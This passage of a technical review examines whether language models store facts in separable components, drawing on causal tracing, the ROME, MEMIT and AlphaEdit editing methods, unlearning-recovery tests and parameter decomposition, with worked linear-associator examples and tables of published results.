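None of these experiments directly shows which weights store a fact. Tracing may show that the activations at "Space Needle" carry information about Seattle by layer 15, but that information could have come from the embeddings or from the weights in any earlier layer. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the subjects' embeddings contained the facts, and the MLP only selected the right one.

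Where and how a model retrieves a fact depends partly on its design. In an ordinary language model, a token can't receive information from later text, so if the subject comes first, its activations can't depend on which fact about it is requested. Diffusion models don't have this limit. In one such model, LLaDA, Guo and colleagues found that the first attention layer copies information about the question's wording to the subject's position. The early MLPs then use this mixture to look up the fact, so different wordings produce different keys for the same fact.

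The best place to make a change in a model depends on the kind of change. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught 25 invented facts to Llama-3.1-8B by training small additions to its weights. The model gave 52.1 per cent correct answers when the additions were in a quarter of its layers near the end, 32.4 per cent when they were in a quarter near the beginning, and 89.6 per cent when they were in all the layers. Late layers were better than early ones for teaching new facts, although tracing points to earlier layers for recalling old facts. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against concluding that such facts have modules of their own.

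Hochman and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the gap between tracing and editing. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step the answer depends on, whether or not the weights at that step store the fact.

### Encoded but not recalled

A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if a model, given the original passage up to the missing name, could supply the name either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. They counted a fact as known if the model could answer four questions without the passage. For the Oasis fact, two questions asked in different words where the band first played, and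 two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they had to answer immediately, and 11 to 12 per cent even when they could reason first.

The definitions explain part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, and its results were independent, 99 per cent of the facts would count as encoded and only 66 per cent as known, even though the tests were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the size of the gap is still weak evidence on its own.

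The effect of reasoning is better evidence. When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall immediately, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. The models seem to have stored something that reasoning helped them retrieve.

Results from reversed questions are harder to interpret. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, reversing the direction generally made no difference or helped. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. But a model that stored the association only from Oasis to the Boardwalk could also pass the multiple-choice test, by checking where each listed band first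 played. A linear associator could do this by trying each option as a key.

Suppressing the Obama neuron also doesn't change any of the model's weights, so the model still stores whatever it stored about Obama, even while it can't answer questions about him.

### Localization and the three senses of "separate"

Even if researchers found exactly which weights store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, that fact would be stored separately only if no other fact used those weights. Tracing the fact to one layer doesn't establish this. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A has just one hidden layer, so all sixteen of its statements are stored there, and none has weights to itself. Tracing a fact to a few neurons isn't enough either if each of them serves several facts.

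Separate components don't require a single location at all. Suppose two layers of a network each hold half of the association between dogs and fur:

first layer = 0.5 × fur × dogᵀ + terms for other facts

second layer = 0.5 × fur × dogᵀ + terms for other facts

Both layers receive the same dog key and add their outputs to the residual stream, so together they return fur. If all the other keys are at right angles to the dog key, deleting both halves of the fact removes it and no others. The fact is spread over two layers and mixed with other facts in each, but it still has its own component. The same could be true of a fact spread over eight layers, so the distributed recall that Hochman and Guo describe is compatible with separate components. However, neither team has divided the weights this way.

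Redundancy could make a component like this hard to detect. If the network answers "fur" whenever the total is above 0.4, either half is enough, so deleting one would leave the answer unchanged. A researcher who tested the layers one at a time might then conclude that neither stored the fact.

The test for separate roles is how selectively an intervention affects recall. Yona and colleagues could suppress facts about Obama without affecting facts about Trump, so the two subjects have partly separate roles in recall. But the neuron they suppressed gives access to both Obama's wife and his birthplace, so suppressing it can't show whether those two facts are separate from each other. Each of Hochman's paths is for a single fact, but a layer on one path may also be on the paths for many other facts.

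Hase and colleagues could change a model's answers about a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little sign of it. Researchers may therefore not need to locate a fact before testing whether they can remove it from the weights.

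## Changing or removing one fact as a test of separate storage

One way to test whether a language model stores a fact separately is to change or remove it and see whether the rest of the model's knowledge stays the same. After a convincing change, the model gives a specific new answer, even when the question is reworded, and its other answers change only if they depend on the new fact. The best-known editing methods reliably produce the new answer, and it usually holds when the question is reworded. However, they do some damage to other facts, and the edited model mostly fails to infer what follows from the new one.

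### Rewriting one association with ROME

Meng and colleagues published an editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), along with their tracing results. It treats the second weight matrix of one middle-layer MLP as a linear associator. To make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, an editor takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The editor runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "The Space Needle", and averages the activations of the MLP's hidden units at the last token of the name.
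2. Find the value. The editor searches for a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. Change the weights so that the key returns the value:

new W = W + (value − W × key) × (C⁻¹ × key)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ × key) · key)

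The first bracket is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records how heavily other keys use each direction. Multiplying the key by the inverse of C turns it away from heavily used directions. The final division makes the edited key return exactly the desired output.

The dog and cat keys from the linear associator show the effect of C. Suppose the other keys are four copies of the dog key, (1, 0), and one copy of (0, 1), and the editor wants to change the answer to the cat key, (0.6, 0.8). C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹ × key is (0.15, 0.8), and its dot product with the cat key is 0.73. The answer to the cat key changes by the full amount, and the answer to the dog key changes by 0.15/0.73, or 21 per cent, of that amount. Without C, the answer to the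 dog key would have changed by 60 per cent of it.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. After an edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one every time for the original wording and for 96.4 per cent of rewordings. The researchers also tested neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is correct, such as other places in Seattle. The correct answer had the higher probability for 75.4 per cent of these, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

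The key represents only the subject, so every fact about the Space Needle shares it, and any separation between its city and its height has to come from the value. ROME also edits facts in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it outputs for Seattle, so changing that answer requires a second edit. Meng and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two directions separately. This is plausible, but a linear associator also retrieves values from keys but not the reverse, so we would expect one-way recall even if the model had stored the fact only once.

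### Protecting the other keys

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, can insert thousands together. It calculates one change for the whole batch:

change in W = R × K₁ᵀ × (C₀ + K₁ × K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K₁ is the key of a new fact, and the matching column of R is what must be added to the current output for that key. C₀ takes the place of C and includes a factor that sets how strongly the method protects old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT have the same two aims, preserving old associations and storing new ones. ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT allows some error in the new value to better preserve old associations. With the same C as before, MEMIT's formula would add only 42 per cent of the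 missing output for the cat key, but the dog key would receive 9 per cent of it instead of 21.

MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed by layer 8, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on. MEMIT recalculates what is missing after editing each layer, because every edit alters the activations in the layers above. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7 per cent of the edited questions correctly and 89.7 per cent of rewordings. Its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts was 26.6 per cent, almost the same as the 27.0 per cent before editing. When Meng and colleagues made the same edits one after another with ROME, accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 per cent.

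Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a projection. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find the directions that those keys don't use, and remove everything else from the planned change. If K₀ contains the protected keys and P is the projection, then

(W + change × P) × K₀ = W × K₀,

so every protected key returns what it did before. If the only protected key is the dog key, the projection turns the cat key, (0.6, 0.8), into (0, 0.8). Scaled so that the cat key gets the full change, this is (0, 1.25), the same vector that changed the cat answer in the linear associator without affecting the dog answer.

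In a real model the protection is only approximate. A sample of 100,000 keys is much larger than the number of hidden units, so it may leave no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if the protected keys use it very little. Their method also protects only the outputs for keys in the sample and other keys that lie in the same directions.

The projection places a new association in directions that other facts hardly use. This shows that the layer has spare parameters, as Network A did, but not that the old fact had a component of its own.

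### Damage to neighbours and decline after many edits

Fang and colleagues reported that after 2,000 batched edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7 per cent with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same result for AlphaEdit, 99.3 per cent, and then continued to 10,000 edits.

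| Edits preferred over the original answer (per cent) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.8 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 15.7 |
| After 2,000 edits | 99.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| After 5,000 edits | 49.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| After 10,000 edits | 69.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 97.8 |

Each test compares two answers, so a score near 50 per cent is no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have filled the limited number of unused directions. That would fit the capacity limits of a linear associator, but it doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

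Long series of edits also damaged other abilities. Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Even after 2,000 edits, the edited models often generated incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the edits or the published code caused this.

Other methods decline after fewer edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that neighbouring facts deteriorated steadily as ROME or MEMIT edits to GPT-J accumulated, although MEMIT lost only about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME. In tests reported in *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave none of the new answers after 1,000 edits with MEMIT, but 97.7 per cent of them after the same number with AlphaEdit.

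AlphaEdit did more damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects than to its knowledge of unrelated facts. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the correct answer for 69.0 per cent of neighbouring subjects, down from 89.5 per cent. Its accuracy on a separate dataset of unrelated facts was 31.9 per cent before the edits and 32.9 per cent after. Overlapping keys would produce this pattern, since similar subjects are likely to have similar keys. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in the model's activation space.

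However, some of the damage comes from the editing method. In the original tests on Llama 3 8B, the score for neighbouring subjects was 67.9 per cent with AlphaEdit and 51.6 per cent with MEMIT, though the model stored its facts the same way in both cases. A better method may do less damage, so the damage from any one method is at best an upper limit on how entangled the facts are.

A failed edit can be equally uninformative. AlphaEdit succeeded with 99.8 per cent of its edits to Qwen2.5 3B but only 45.3 per cent on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks the method's assumption that a change in the weights simply adds to the stream. The lower success rate therefore doesn't establish that Gemma's facts are harder to separate than Qwen's.

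### Updating what follows from a fact

Some changes to other answers are not damage at all. If an editor changes the team Lionel Messi plays for, the model should also change its answer about which league he plays in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 5,000 edits, RippleEdits, to test such consequences. They used six tests, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

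- Logical generalization: Prince is now Nicholas's brother too.
- Composition with facts about the new answer: Nicholas's profession is now the profession of one of Prince's siblings.
- Composition with facts about another subject: Nicholas is now a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it.
- Aliases: the edit also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
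- Other relations: Prince's mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled the consequences better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. The models could therefore work out at least some consequences of a new fact, so not all of their failures after weight edits were failures of reasoning. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and their performance drops further when a question requires more steps.

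These failures may occur because the edit changes the fact at only one of the points where the model uses it, so they aren't clear evidence that a model stores each fact in isolation. Suppose an editor changes the capital of Italy to Milan and then asks for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands. The question doesn't name Italy, so the model has to work out the country first, and it may then look up the capital in layers above the one that the editor changed.

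Results from Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, support this explanation. They traced how models answer multi-step questions and found that intermediate subjects activate neurons in later layers, which supply the next answer. Their method edits both the layers that carry the intermediate subject and the later layers that respond to it. On these questions, it outperformed the best earlier method by 9 per cent on GPT-J and 37 per cent on Qwen3 8B. Leaving out the later layers lowered performance by 40 per cent. A model may thus store what we would count as one fact in two places, or store it once and read it by two routes.

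Yang and colleagues also found that similar facts depend on many of the same neurons. Zeroing the 1 per cent of neurons most important for a category, such as capitals or languages, lowered accuracy on that category by more than 90 per cent, whereas zeroing a random 1 per cent lowered it by 8 to 9 per cent. This shows some separation between categories, but it doesn't show that one capital is stored separately from another.

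An edit to one fact can also change related answers because of the network's geometry rather than logic. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes work that uses the similarity between facts' gradients to predict which related facts an edit will update. A related answer may therefore change correctly only because it happened to depend on the weights in a similar way to the edited one. To show that a model has inferred the change, a researcher would need cases where the correct update differs from the one the gradients favour.

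### Original facts that survive an edit

ROME changes a single layer, so other layers may still contribute "Seattle" after an edit has made the model answer "Paris". In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for such surviving facts. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits and trained one mask for all of them, which sets the same positions in the edited weight matrix to zero for every edit. They trained the mask to make the original answers more probable than the new ones while removing few weights and keeping predictions close to the unedited model's.

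They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits they hadn't used in training. An edit counted as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the new one. The mask removed 10 to 15 per cent of the weights in the edited layer and reversed 82 per cent of the edits in GPT-2 XL, 79 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and 68 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Similar masks reversed 70 to 78 per cent of MEMIT edits. On a stricter measure, which required the model's first choice to match the unedited model's, the success rate was 60 to 78 per cent.

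The mask could not have supplied a fact about a subject it had never been trained on, such as that Marie Curie discovered radium, so the original facts must have survived somewhere in the model, either in other layers or in the rest of the edited layer. The training and test edits involved the same ten relations, so the mask may have learned to favour common answers, but this is unlikely to explain most of the matches.

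Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed the model towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the unedited layer pushed it towards the original. Attention in later layers drew heavily on this signal, while the later MLPs worked much as before. The mask removed the surge in attention. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

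Different edits depend on the same weights, but this may be due more to the editing method than to the facts. ROME multiplies every key by the same C⁻¹, which turns all its edits towards directions that other keys seldom use. Many edits could therefore rely on the same weights regardless of how the model stored the original facts. Holmov and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, whose projection also favours such directions.

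Their result limits what a clean edit can show. If ROME makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris and leaves other landmarks alone, the model can evidently take on a new association for one subject. But if the old association is still in the model, the edit hasn't separated it from the model's other contents.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove facts from a model without replacing them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish removing a fact from hiding it. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A method has removed this fact only if the weights would have ended up the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been 1949. In their notation,

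I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. This definition doesn't require the fact to have had a location.

No one can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They chose facts that don't help a model guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model could answer again, it could not have learned the answers from the retraining, so the information must still have been in its weights.

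On facts from its original training, Llama 3 8B regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy it would have had without unlearning. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as they did little harm to the model's other knowledge. One method trained the model away from the correct answers, another disrupted its activations on the relevant text, and the third trained it on wrong answers.

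The 88 per cent includes lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 80 per cent on questions with four options, for instance, the retrained one would score about 70. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, so the retrained model would have recovered about 82 per cent of the original's advantage over chance, and most of the information would still have survived.

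Unlearning seems more likely to have left the facts intact behind a common block, which retraining on some of them removed. The facts could instead have been entangled, so that the retraining repaired weights that the others also used, but this explanation fits less well because the facts were independent. Training on one item does change the answers to others with overlapping patterns, but when the correct answers are unrelated, it should push about as many of them in the wrong direction as in the right one. If a single change hid every answer, undoing it for some facts would help with all of them. Holmov and colleagues' mask suggests the same explanation for edits, since training it on one set of facts also restored others.

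A shared block on access to several facts doesn't show how those facts are stored, since one lock can secure either a filing cabinet or a box of shredded, mixed-up letters.

The results were different for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it randomly generated birthdays and then applied the same methods. With two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35 per cent of its accuracy. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse, but they had only one such dataset. Low recovery is also ambiguous, because a method might hide each fact behind a separate block. Retraining on some facts would then leave the others hidden, and they would wrongly appear to have been removed.

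### Models with separate storage by design

Most of these experiments use a model whose way of storing facts is unknown. In a few, researchers chose in advance where to store some of the facts, which makes it possible to check what the tests detect.

Deeb and Roger taught a model another set of random birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, so that only weights in the first half could store them. They then fixed the first half and trained the second to stop giving some of the birthdays while still giving the rest. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the birthdays they wanted to hide, but was 82 per cent on those they wanted to keep. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly brought accuracy on others back to 83 per cent.

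The weights that stored the birthdays had not changed during the unlearning. Instead, the later layers had learned to distinguish the birthdays to be hidden from the others. One content can therefore be removed from a model's answers without the others even if the weights that store them all stay the same. Someone who looked only at the answers would have seen a fairly selective removal and might have inferred that each birthday was stored in its own place.

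In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) compared small transformers with and without a built-in memory. The memory consisted of 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that chose among them. Models with the memory used it three times while answering a question. Niu trained the models on about 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two of them. For example, if Anna's mother is Beth and Beth was born in Leeds, the answer to "Where was Anna's mother born?" is Leeds. If an editor changes Anna's mother to Carol, who was born in York, the answer should change to York.

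In the two designs with a memory, successful edits carried over to 71 to 96 per cent of the combined questions, depending on the training run. In an ordinary transformer, edits carried over to 0 to 3 per cent, although every edit had changed the answer to the direct question. According to Niu, this is because a memory gives each fact an identifiable place, which the model reads both for direct questions and for steps in longer ones.

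The ordinary transformer may also have memorized the answers to the combined questions, since it could answer combinations like those it had trained on but scored near chance on new kinds. If it stored "Anna's mother was born in Leeds" as a separate item in its weights, changing Anna's mother would leave that item alone, and the failure to update would be a sign of more separation between contents, not less. But memorization can't be the whole explanation. A third design, which had no memory but passed its activations through the same layers four times, learned to answer new combinations, yet edits still carried over in only 4 to 30 per cent of cases.

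Even the built-in memory did not separate the facts completely. With 40,000 facts spread evenly across 128 experts, each expert would hold about 300. In the model that combined a memory with repeated layers, an edit changed about 0.1 per cent of randomly chosen unrelated answers, but between 5 and 50 per cent of the answers that depended on the same expert. Some facts were also stored outside the memory, since this model still recalled a third of them with the memory switched off.

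Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps every edit in an external store. GRACE, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested, keeps a list of entries and applies one whenever the model's activations come close enough to the pattern stored with it. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models, the edited models gave the new answer to every edited prompt and left at least 99.8 per cent of their answers about other subjects unchanged. But they gave the new answer to no more than 1 per cent of reworded prompts. GRACE's entries are stored separately, but on this test each one works more like a reply to a particular wording than like a fact.

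SCAN, Liu and colleagues' method, also keeps its edits outside the original weights, but matches a question to an edit by the features active at the last token of the subject's name. In the same test it gave the new answer to between 87 and 98 per cent of reworded prompts and left 92 to 95 per cent of the other answers unchanged. The two methods differ mainly in how they match questions to edits. SCAN's broader rule catches most rewordings but sometimes applies an edit to the wrong subject, which GRACE's narrow rule rarely does, though it misses most rewordings.

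## Splitting trained weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits a network's trained weights into a sum of components, and researchers then work out what each component does. Unlike editing or erasing a fact, it doesn't require them to choose the fact first. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Since there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, they imposed three conditions. The components must add up to the trained weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

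### What the conditions pick out

The corrected dog and cat matrix, with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), returns fur for the dog key (1, 0) and paws for the cat key (0.6, 0.8). Its singular value decomposition has two terms, and both are needed to produce the correct output for either key. The only split that produces each key's output from a single term is fur × (1, −0.75) plus paws × (0, 1.25). These are the same terms that separated the two facts before. Finding them requires knowing the keys, but not which value goes with which key.

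The same conditions split the matrix produced by simple addition, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), into (1, 0.6) × (1, −0.75) plus (0.6, 1) × (0, 1.25), so the dog term returns 0.6 of paws as well as fur. The conditions recover the matrix's output for each key, including the crosstalk, rather than the associations that the trainer added.

An analyst who wants the part of a matrix that serves one chosen memory can calculate it directly. The formula in *AI Engram* (2026) is

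W⁺ = W × Σ⁺ × (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹,

where Σ⁺ records how strongly the chosen inputs use each direction and Σ⁻ does the same for the other inputs. (A pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse where necessary.) If the dog key is the chosen input, the formula extracts fur × (1, −0.75) from the corrected matrix, as before. But the analyst has to decide which inputs belong to the memory, whereas parameter decomposition has to discover the grouping.

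### Random ablation

In the original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component is a full set of weights for the network. For each input, gradients estimate how much each component matters. The k most important components then run without the others, and training adjusts them to match the original network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that each component takes as much memory as the network, that the researcher has to guess k, and that gradients often estimate importance poorly.

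Their own method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁ × V₁ᵀ + U₂ × V₂ᵀ + … + U_C × V_Cᵀ.

Each term has the form of an association in a linear associator. It responds to one direction of the input, V, and produces output along one direction, U. The matrix can be split into more terms than it has rows or columns.

For every input, small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, a number from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

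m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 gets a random strength. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three kinds of error:

- Faithfulness: the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
- Reconstruction: D(f(x | W′), f(x | W)), the difference between the outputs of the network with masked weights, W′, and the original network. One version masks every matrix at once and another masks one at a time.
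- Minimality: the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive number that the researcher sets.

The random strengths guard against fake decompositions. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* explains that a set of invented components could reproduce the outputs if a filler component that is never active made up the difference between them and the real weights. The codebook that can match any network to any algorithm is a similar case. But turning on the supposedly inactive components at random spoils the output of such a fake.

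### Networks with known structure

The simplest test is a toy network that compresses five inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them at five outputs. Only a few inputs are active at once. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a run in which the method had 20 subcomponents available. It found the five directions that represent the inputs, used one subcomponent for each, and shrank the other fifteen almost to nothing. Five contents can therefore have separate components in a two-dimensional space. This works on the output side because the activation function removes the interference that the unused components would cause.

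Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix between the two layers, which doesn't change the model's output. The model needs both of that matrix's subcomponents for every input. The method returns one of many equally good pairs, but since the two are always active together, a researcher can group them into a single component. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of the toy models they tried, including two on which the attribution-based method had performed poorly.

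Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the decomposition to transformers, starting with one that had two attention layers and had to repeat whatever token had followed an earlier marker. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps: the model records that the token follows the marker, then finds that token when it reaches the final marker. Five of the six matrices they analysed needed only one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carries the token's identity, needed 11 to distinguish 128 possible tokens, with about five active at a time, so most tokens had no subcomponent to themselves.

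### Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods

Christensen and Smith also decomposed the language model GPT-2 small, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Removing the directions of one athlete's subcomponents from the original model greatly lowered the probability of his sport and had little effect on the other's. The model could still name Tiger Woods when given a prompt about golf's most famous athlete.

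This result comes closest to showing one component for one fact, but two sentences are too few to establish that. Bryant appears in this data only as a basketball player, so a component for the fact that he plays basketball would look the same as one that, like the Obama neuron, gives access to everything the model stores about him.

Using so little data also leaves most of the model's weights idle, and training can build computations from them that the original model never performed. To make this harder, Christensen and Smith added reconstruction errors measured with only some of the layers replaced at a time.

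### Decomposing a whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random ablations, their training includes a search for the combination of ablations that does the most damage. They also added a penalty for subcomponents that many inputs need. If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to

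s × log₂(1 + s).

With p = 1, a subcomponent that six inputs need costs about 16.8, while two that three inputs need cost 12 between them.

The researchers split the 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 were important at any one token. The table shows how well different selections of subcomponents predict text. Its last column gives the fraction of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

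| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82 |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

So a small share of the subcomponents reproduces a rough version of the model. Deliberately harmful ablations are a harder test. After 20 steps of searching for them, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40, which means the output had changed completely. Bushnaq and colleagues want a decomposition to withstand more than this, but not every attack, because a search can exploit traces of interference that hardly ever matter.

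After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone are enough to raise this to 0.895. Some carry information about being female from "princess" to the next word, and others detect the verb and favour a pronoun. These six do not fully account for the prediction, however. When the researchers adversarially restored other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A selection of 150 subcomponents was largely robust to this test, but it still gave "her" a probability of only 0.443.

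### Mechanisms or facts?

Each subcomponent in these examples is used for many facts. One of the six subcomponents for "her" responds to women's names, sentences about women, and some scientific text. Of the 150 subcomponents for the princess, 95 also appear at the same positions for "The prince lost". Others respond to forms of "to be", words about time, or unclosed brackets.

Bushnaq and colleagues might have missed more specific components. They counted a subcomponent as in use if its average importance exceeded one in a million. A subcomponent that the model needed only to recall where Oasis played their first gig would almost certainly fall below that threshold. They also left out the embeddings, where Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers stored their facts.

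For Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A, we can partly work out the answer. A rank-one component reads a weighted sum of the codes for the animal and the attribute, so for any such component,

reading for "Dogs have fur" + reading for "Cats have paws" = reading for "Dogs have paws" + reading for "Cats have fur".

If three of these readings are zero, the fourth must be too. So any component of the first weight matrix that responds to "Dogs have fur" must also respond to at least one of the other three statements. It could respond to dogs in general or to fur in general.

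A network trained on a known list of unrelated facts would make a better test than one trained on ordinary text, because researchers could compare its components with the list. *Computation in superposition* describes a suitable task, recognizing valid pairs of first and last names, and compares a network built by hand with a trained one. If each name has its own input, the argument about dogs and cats applies, and the first matrix could have components for "Michael" and for "Jordan" but none that responds only to the pair.

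### Sorting weights by loss curvature

A coarser method separates kinds of content instead of individual mechanisms. It uses loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage depends on precise weights, so it has high curvature in some directions, but those directions differ from passage to passage. A direction with a curvature of 50 for one passage in a thousand and 0 for the rest averages only 0.05, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1. Directions with low average curvature therefore tend to be ones that few inputs use.

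Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied this to the language model OLMo-2 7B. They wrote each MLP matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, using the main directions of the layer's inputs and of the error gradients at its outputs. Then they estimated the curvature of each term and deleted the flattest ones in three layers. On passages that the model had recited almost perfectly, exact recitation fell to 3.4 per cent. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

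| Task | Performance kept (per cent of original) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

The edit harmed recall of facts more than reasoning but less than recitation. Accuracy hardly fell on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78 per cent on who runs a company. This fits the idea that the model stores well-known facts in directions that many inputs use and obscure ones in directions of their own. But flat directions don't contain only memorized items. In one word problem, the edited model correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that some flat directions may be used for precise calculation. They don't claim that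 the edit removes memories permanently.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated exactly what Merullo and colleagues had approximated. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorize. Keeping about 45 of the most sensitive directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the classifier's accuracy on photographs but left its accuracy on the noise below 30 per cent. In the last layer, the method could not separate the two kinds of image at all. When they instead mislabelled a tenth of the photographs, the separation in a late layer was clearer if they calculated sensitivity from correctly labelled photographs alone.

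The boundary between memorized and general content therefore depends partly on the layer and on the data the analyst uses. Bernstein and colleagues add that their method can't make a network forget one chosen example. It removes memorized items together, so it doesn't show that they are separate from one another.

### Is there one right decomposition?

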